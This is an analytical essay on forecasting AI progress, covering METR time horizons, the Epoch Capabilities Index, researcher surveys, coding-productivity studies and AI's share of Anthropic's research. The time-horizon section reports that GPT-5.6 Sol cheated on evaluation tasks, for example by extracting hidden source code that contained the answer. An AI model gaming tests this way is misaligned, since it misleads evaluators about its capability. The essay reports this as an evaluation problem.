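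The fit uses no release dates, so it does not force capability to rise in a straight line over time. Ho and colleagues still found that the best models improved by a fairly steady 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's improvement is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The ECI rescales these scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

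The ECI also tracks METR's measure fairly well. Among models with both measures, a straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85 percent of the variation. By that fit, a steady capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, which increase 7.6-fold a year and double about every four months.

A single number per model hides differences in how well the model does on different kinds of task. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because almost every model scores near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

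Distances on the ECI scale also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A ten-point gain near 130 need not represent the same increase in ability as a ten-point gain near 160, so a steady rise in the ECI does not necessarily mean that ability is rising steadily.

### Did progress speed up, and is it still speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts this acceleration at 90 percent, and reports a smaller one of 40 percent in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI warns that its ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later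 one.

To look for accelerations, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, placed at whichever date best fits the data. They count a change as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On the historical data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just under their threshold.

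Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months of its start. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent in the worst conditions. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only about 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one, which is slightly below the Bayes factor of 3 for a borderline clinical trial. They therefore treat a detection as a reason to investigate further.

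Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), it found strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The measures may share a bias, since all of them use well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind.

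After a single change of pace, the new rate stays constant, whereas under continuing acceleration it keeps rising. If the ECI gains 15 points a year from April 2024, it gains 30 in two years, but if the yearly rate starts at 15 and keeps nearly doubling every two years, it gains about 42. Estimates of the rate since 2024 run from 14 to about 16 points a year, depending on the start date and the version of the index. Epoch AI found that the best score has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This looks like one change of pace followed by steady progress.

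METR's three doubling times get shorter as the window gets more recent, but a single change in the growth rate is enough to produce that pattern, without continuing acceleration. If horizons doubled every 240 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days after that, and new models came out at even intervals from 2019 to 2025, a trend line through all the models would give a doubling time of about 180 days. A line starting in 2023 would give 107 days, and one starting in 2024 would give 90. The results differ because the two longer windows mix the slower and faster periods in different proportions.

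How soon each new standard is reached depends on whether growth has sped up once or is still accelerating. When time horizons double at a constant rate, going from one hour to two takes as long as going from 80 hours to 160. A faster constant rate shortens every doubling equally, and only continuing acceleration makes each doubling quicker than the one before.

METR's data alone aren't enough to determine which shape is right. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the horizons up to December 2025: a steady exponential, two curves that bend upward, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but made very different forecasts, and the one that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one working month. One of METR's researchers replied that the other shapes would probably fit the data from 2019 badly. When the older models were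 added, the fits were still close, although no single smooth curve fitted the change of pace well.

METR's own comparison of fits for models up to March 2025 strongly favoured the exponential over a straight line and over a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Those alternatives are extreme, so the comparison does little to rule out a gentle upward bend from the exponential trend.

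There is also a theoretical reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually. A system that could do any task a person can, whatever its length, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. METR accepts this argument but notes that there is little data on how fast the doubling time would shrink. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumed rate of shrinkage alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

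The rate of progress on the ECI may have changed again by late 2026. Globaia puts the best score at 174 but gives no date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, so if 174 was the record a year later, the gain was about 20 points, which is above the earlier rate. But the interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score extends to 158, which would reduce the gain to about 16.

The other figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI and including unreleased models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR reached conclusions on it. METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than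 would be ideal. A doubling inside one company would be a second change of pace within three years and would weaken the case for a single break, but outsiders can't yet check it as they can check public benchmark scores.

### Where the tasks run out

By the end of 2026, the slow line from Opus 4.5 reaches 22 hours and the fast line reaches 124. METR's tests can't distinguish between the two, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest. Shorter tasks have been scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

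When a model can do most of the long tasks, its 50 percent point depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and results on short tasks can move it a long way. METR showed this with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed at very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

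Other reasonable choices affect the estimate as much. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from five public machine-learning research tasks, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five.

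The human completion times are also rough. METR calculates that 80 percent of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore likely to be overestimated, which inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

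The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, depends almost entirely on how one counts the attempts in which it cheated. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How cheating counts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings left to 167 hours |
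|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given | none |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The slow and fast lines from Opus 4.5 give about 11 and 28 hours for late June. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol falls almost exactly on the slow line, although the interval also includes the fast one. With cheating excluded, it is far above both. Under the most generous rule, it has already passed the working month. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It was therefore using the trend to judge the measurement, although measurements are normally used to test the trend.

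### Different work and different people

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs through the screen, though with less robust data. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. Horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially.

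If time horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon lags the other by a fixed time. A gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take about three to three and a half years at 196 days per doubling, or about a year and a half at 89 days. A forecast for software therefore needs a further assumption before it can be applied to office work in general.

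Time horizons also depend on whose working times are used. Most of METR's human times come from contractors who had never seen the code before. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon of a working month thus means a month of work by a capable newcomer, which an experienced employee might finish in one to four working days.

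Models do worse on work that is not well specified. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether conditions change while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Success improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which gives some support for extending the trend line beyond tidy tasks. But all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR notes that it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean, because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, such as feedback from a manager.

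### If computing grows more slowly

Any extended line assumes that whatever produced the past growth will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that this was mainly growth in computing. In their model, a horizon depends on the computing used for training, multiplied by the quality of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also take computing. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth rate of methods settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing for experiments. Both horizons and computing grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model gives a simple rule:

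future horizon growth = future computing growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth)

If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons take twice as long to double. On the slow trend line from Opus 4.5, halving that growth from the start would delay a time horizon of one working month from July 2028 to early 2031. The delay is longer than it would be if methods kept improving at their old pace, because in this model a shortage of computing power also slows the search for better methods.

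Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

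As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the developers had used the same methods within each family. Time horizons increased with computing at a similar rate in both families and on several benchmarks. The largest models gained somewhat less than the line predicts, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

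The model's result could change if either of two assumptions is wrong. The model assumes that computing limits research and labour does not, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. It also assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate, which the change of pace in 2024 calls into question. If the growth of horizons sped up while the growth of computing did not, the ratio in the rule is not fixed.

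Growth in computing may still explain the fast rate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the rate to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies could multiply that spending quickly while it was a small part of their total, but once it makes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total. The essay therefore forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

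The effect of a slowdown also depends on the assumed doubling time. If computing growth does not slow until 2028, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days would reach a working month about a year before the slowdown starts, so the slowdown would not change that date. A horizon that doubles every 196 days would still be short of a working month when the slowdown began, so the slowdown would delay the date by an amount that depends on how sharply computing growth fell.

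## How past forecasts and milestone surveys turned out

People were forecasting AI long before there were trend lines to extend, and some of their dates have now passed. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the talk, and a program first earned a higher rating than any human after 49 years. Although chess has clear rules, reaching these milestones took four to five times as long as Simon predicted.

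In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if people managed it within a century at all. That gives a range from 1972 to 1989. Good expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an "explosion" in science. In 1962 he dated this explosion to 1978. By 1970 his date for a machine far cleverer than any human was 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

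For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources, partly to see whether such optimism was typical. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some early researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Some famous quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

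Famous predictions are a poor sample of what researchers believed. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, and only about a quarter were anywhere near as optimistic as Simon and Good.

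### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four much larger surveys of people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider what is feasible, not what businesses will adopt, and assume science continues without major disruption.

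In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combine the survey answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging the curves require judgement.

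The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Wait | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
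| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in the first six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the latest survey. (Portfolio gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 survey.)

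The last column is a reason to be careful with all these dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet respondents put the date for occupations 56 to 104 years after the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference between the questions is that people answered the one about occupations after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

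Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. This 17-year difference is almost as large as the 19-year shift in the forecast date between 2016 and 2024.

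The sample could bias the dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its names from.

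### Thirty-two milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, which are easier to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones as of 2023 and concluded that the researchers had done remarkably well. They had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The only milestone they had been 90 percent sure of that did not happen on time was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

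All six milestones in Alexander's table that came early had a median date of 2026. These results are censored, because in 2023 a milestone dated 2026 could already count as early but not yet as late. The other nine with that date were still undecided. A fairer test is the set of nine milestones that the researchers had dated before 2023. AI reached one of them (poker) on time and three up to a year late, and had not reached the other five. So the researchers were too optimistic about the tasks they considered easiest and too cautious about several that they expected to take a decade.

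In 2022 AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again, and this time Alexander found nine that came early and none that came late. This count is also less informative than it looks, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The better evidence of error is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening as early as they did. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. A poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, met five more milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

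Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. He compares this to Platt's law, a half-serious observation that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away. The medians in his tables fit this suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. The typical milestone's date moved three years later between the two surveys, compared with the six years it would have moved if the wait had stayed the same.

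The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the order in which AI reached the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove publishable mathematical theorems was 2066. In 2023 respondents still expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove such theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. GPT-6 Astra has since solved two of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, which suggests that AI will prove publishable theorems well before 2066.

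### Estimating the date from progress so far

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a method that doesn't ask anyone for a date. He asks researchers how far their own subfield has come toward human-level ability over a given period, then assumes that it will continue at the same average pace. If a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, then:

years left = *T* ÷ *f* − *T*

Hanson asked roughly 15 people he met how much of the distance to human-level AI had been covered in 20 years, and most answered less than 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). At a constant rate, an answer of 5 percent implies another 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts the answers into a median of 372 years from 2020, which would put human-level AI in 2392.

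The 2016 survey asked a similar question, and the results depended heavily on how long people had worked in their subfield.

| Who answered | Number of people | Implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample (at least 20 years in the subfield) | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
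| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The method's very late dates come from people with long careers. For the whole 2016 sample, it gave the same date as asking directly, and in 2023 it gave 19 years, five years sooner than the direct answer.

If progress speeds up, people who extrapolate from long careers will give dates that are too late, even when they judge the past perfectly. Suppose a subfield advances by 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive five-year periods, and human level is at 100 units. Someone who has been there for all 20 years has seen 15 percent of the distance covered, which implies another 113 years at the same average rate. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen 8 of the remaining 93 units covered, which implies 53 years. If progress keeps doubling every five years, the subfield will reach human level in about 13 years.

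In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, between 56 and 67 percent of respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. However, AI Impacts suggests that the pattern could also arise because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. The method also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If a few slow subfields are essential, even the veterans' dates could be too early.

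### Does the wait shrink by a year each year?

If a forecast date never changes, the wait shrinks by one year each year. More generally:

yearly change in the wait = yearly change in the forecast date − 1

Under Platt's law the date moves back a year every year, so the wait never changes. Real forecasts have done almost everything else.

| Forecast | Period | Change in the date | Change in the wait, per year |
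|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts surveys) | 2016 to 2024 | 19 years earlier | −3.4 years |
| Typical milestone (same surveys) | 2016 to 2022 | 3 years later | −0.5 years |
| Good's thinking machine | 1962 to 1970 | 16 years later | +1 year |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | August 2025 to July 2026 | 16 months later | +0.5 years |

The trend in the first row depends on the starting date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The December 2024 forecast of 2042 falls within that range. Measured from the older survey, the wait has shrunk by roughly a year each year, although the two surveys asked different groups of people. Extending the first row would bring the wait to zero in about 2030, but its average is a poor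 basis for a forecast because 13 of the row's 19 years come from the single jump between 2022 and 2023.

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make forecasts, and its headline figures give more weight to forecasters with good records. In August 2025, its median date for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, about 20 months away. In July 2026, it was August 2028, about 25 months away. Alexander describes earlier swings in this forecast, which started at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped steeply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger language model.

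If the forecast wait for an event grows over time, that doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 6.7 percent chance of happening in any year. It then has even odds of happening within ten years, and if a year passes without it, the forecast wait is still ten years. Under Laplace's rule, which Open Philanthropy's report used for AI, the wait grows. After *n* years without success, the odds of success within the next *n* + 1 years are even, so each further year of failure adds a year to the wait. The change on Metaculus falls between these two cases. People who were unsure of the date should move it back somewhat when a year passes without the event.

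The expected wait in the AI Impacts surveys shrank by more than three years per year, which is faster than the passage of time alone can explain. Respondents must have changed their minds about how hard the problem is or how quickly the field is moving, unless the change comes from a different mix of people answering.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Recent forecasts of test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and the best model by the end of 2030 to solve 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached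 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only 5 problems out of 15, and the previous leading models had solved 3 between them. The 2030 forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast.

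The experts' forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every 216 days, close to the slow trend since 2019. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. The experts therefore seem to have expected progress to slow soon after 2026.

While some forecasts were too low, participants in another survey mostly came close on 2025 benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so we can't use accuracy on the next year's scores to judge whose long-range date to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 169 people's 2022 answers to 38 short-range questions and found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally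 well overall.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. When its authors graded it against events, they found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. Expert panels can thus underestimate progress on individual tests while enthusiasts overestimate the progress of AI as a whole.

One trend-based forecast may have been fairly accurate. ForecastBench tests how well AI models predict events, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best models had improved by 0.015 points in a year and were 0.017 points behind superforecasters. By extending the trend, it estimated that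 models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute announced in July 2026 that models had caught up with superforecasters.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what the scores measure. On questions taken from prediction markets, a forecaster receives the current market price, and no forecaster on the site has reliably beaten it. A model could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price.

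### Why tests can fall while the general date moves back

The wording of the general questions is part of the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert on its panel gives an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, which implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

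The date is much closer under a looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said it already existed, and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years. The same forecaster could give both dates without contradiction, because the definitions differ. But the sample is small and the respondents were different people, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

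The rules for settling a question can also push back its forecast date. According to Alexander, Metaculus's easier question requires one system that can do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The question settles only when the last condition is met, so if models meet four early but struggle with the fifth, the forecast moves back even in a year of rapid progress. Somebody also has to run the tests. One highly ranked forecaster, in a comment Alexander quotes, worried more about whether any AI *would* take them all than about whether one could.

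Some questions ask people to predict other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two numbers can differ widely. If every member gives the scenario a 40 percent chance and expects the panel to agree once the facts are in, each member's best single guess is that almost nobody will choose it.

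A system can do well on a test of single tasks and still fail at a job that combines many of them. If a job requires 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also seem to have treated jobs differently from tasks. Between 2016 and 2023, their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years closer. Over the same period, their dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople moved further away, and AI researcher was the only one of the four occupations in the survey whose date moved closer.

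## What has changed outside the tests

Calling the present a turning point is a claim about AI's consequences. Test scores matter to the economy only if the systems that earn them also do useful work, and if that work adds to what people produce and use. Many forecasts of sudden change also depend on AI speeding up AI research, so that each advance helps produce the next.

### From test scores to useful work

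Self-driving cars show how far a good test result can be from a finished product. They did well in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, points out that sixteen years later such cars had driven millions of miles without a driver but still weren't ready for general use. It suggests that engineers discover the later problems only by solving the earlier ones. For example, a car has to be able to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to encounter a fire hose across the road, or people who put traffic cones on its bonnet to confuse it.

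The best measurements come from programming, where each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. Some tools complete code as a person types, some write and edit code alongside the person, and the newest do a whole task alone. The paper compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

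| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review, combine and launch what the tools write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of work in which both count equally, that elasticity gives:

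output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching people on their previous twelve weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but it could still inflate their estimates somewhat. A randomised trial they cite avoids the problem, and it found that AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent slower. That trial used tools from early 2025, and other studies of agents have found gains of 35 to 40 percent.

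Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller effect. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, but people contributed only 3.6 percent more code online per quarter than they would have without it. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because this study's average includes light users and non-users, while the earlier figure covers only people who had adopted every kind of tool.

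### From useful work to economic output

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Because a release adds little to the economy if nobody uses it, the researchers also used downloads or ratings to measure the total use of new apps in their first three months. That total has not risen in any of the four marketplaces.

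A growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience, so people don't seem to be switching to niche apps that suit them better, which would be a benefit even if total use stayed the same. The new apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a large gain could most easily go unnoticed.

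Adoption by firms is rising, but more slowly than benchmark scores. The US Census Bureau, asking the same question both times, found that about 18 percent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. During roughly the same months, the best score on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems tripled. The Census figure doesn't measure how extensively each firm uses AI. A shop that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a company that runs its accounts with agents, so firms that already use AI could use it much more extensively without changing the share.

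Executives report little effect so far. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a survey of more than 5,000 of them in which nine in ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. (Together those numbers imply slightly fewer workers.)

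Output statistics leave out part of the benefit of AI. When researchers asked people how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots, the answers implied a value well above what the companies earn from them. This suggests that life has changed more than measured output has, but we can learn little from it about whether the economy has departed from its earlier trend.

### From AI-assisted research to faster AI progress

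AI companies adopt their own tools quickly, so one would expect the earliest large effect there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progression from people writing code on laptops in 2021 to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. It dates the stage at which agents build their own successors as "20XX?".

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. It rates tasks from level 0, with no AI, to level 5, with no human. At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above,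 where AI does large pieces of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

These are Anthropic's own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work.

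Even if we knew AI's exact share of the work, we could not calculate from it how much faster progress is. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because some of what Anthropic's roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents do may be work that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck, much as Demirer and colleagues found among developers generally.

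Direct estimates of the pace are harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. This could be consistent with the doubling METR reportedly found in the autumn, since more chips and staff also speed up progress, and a recent doubling may not last. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

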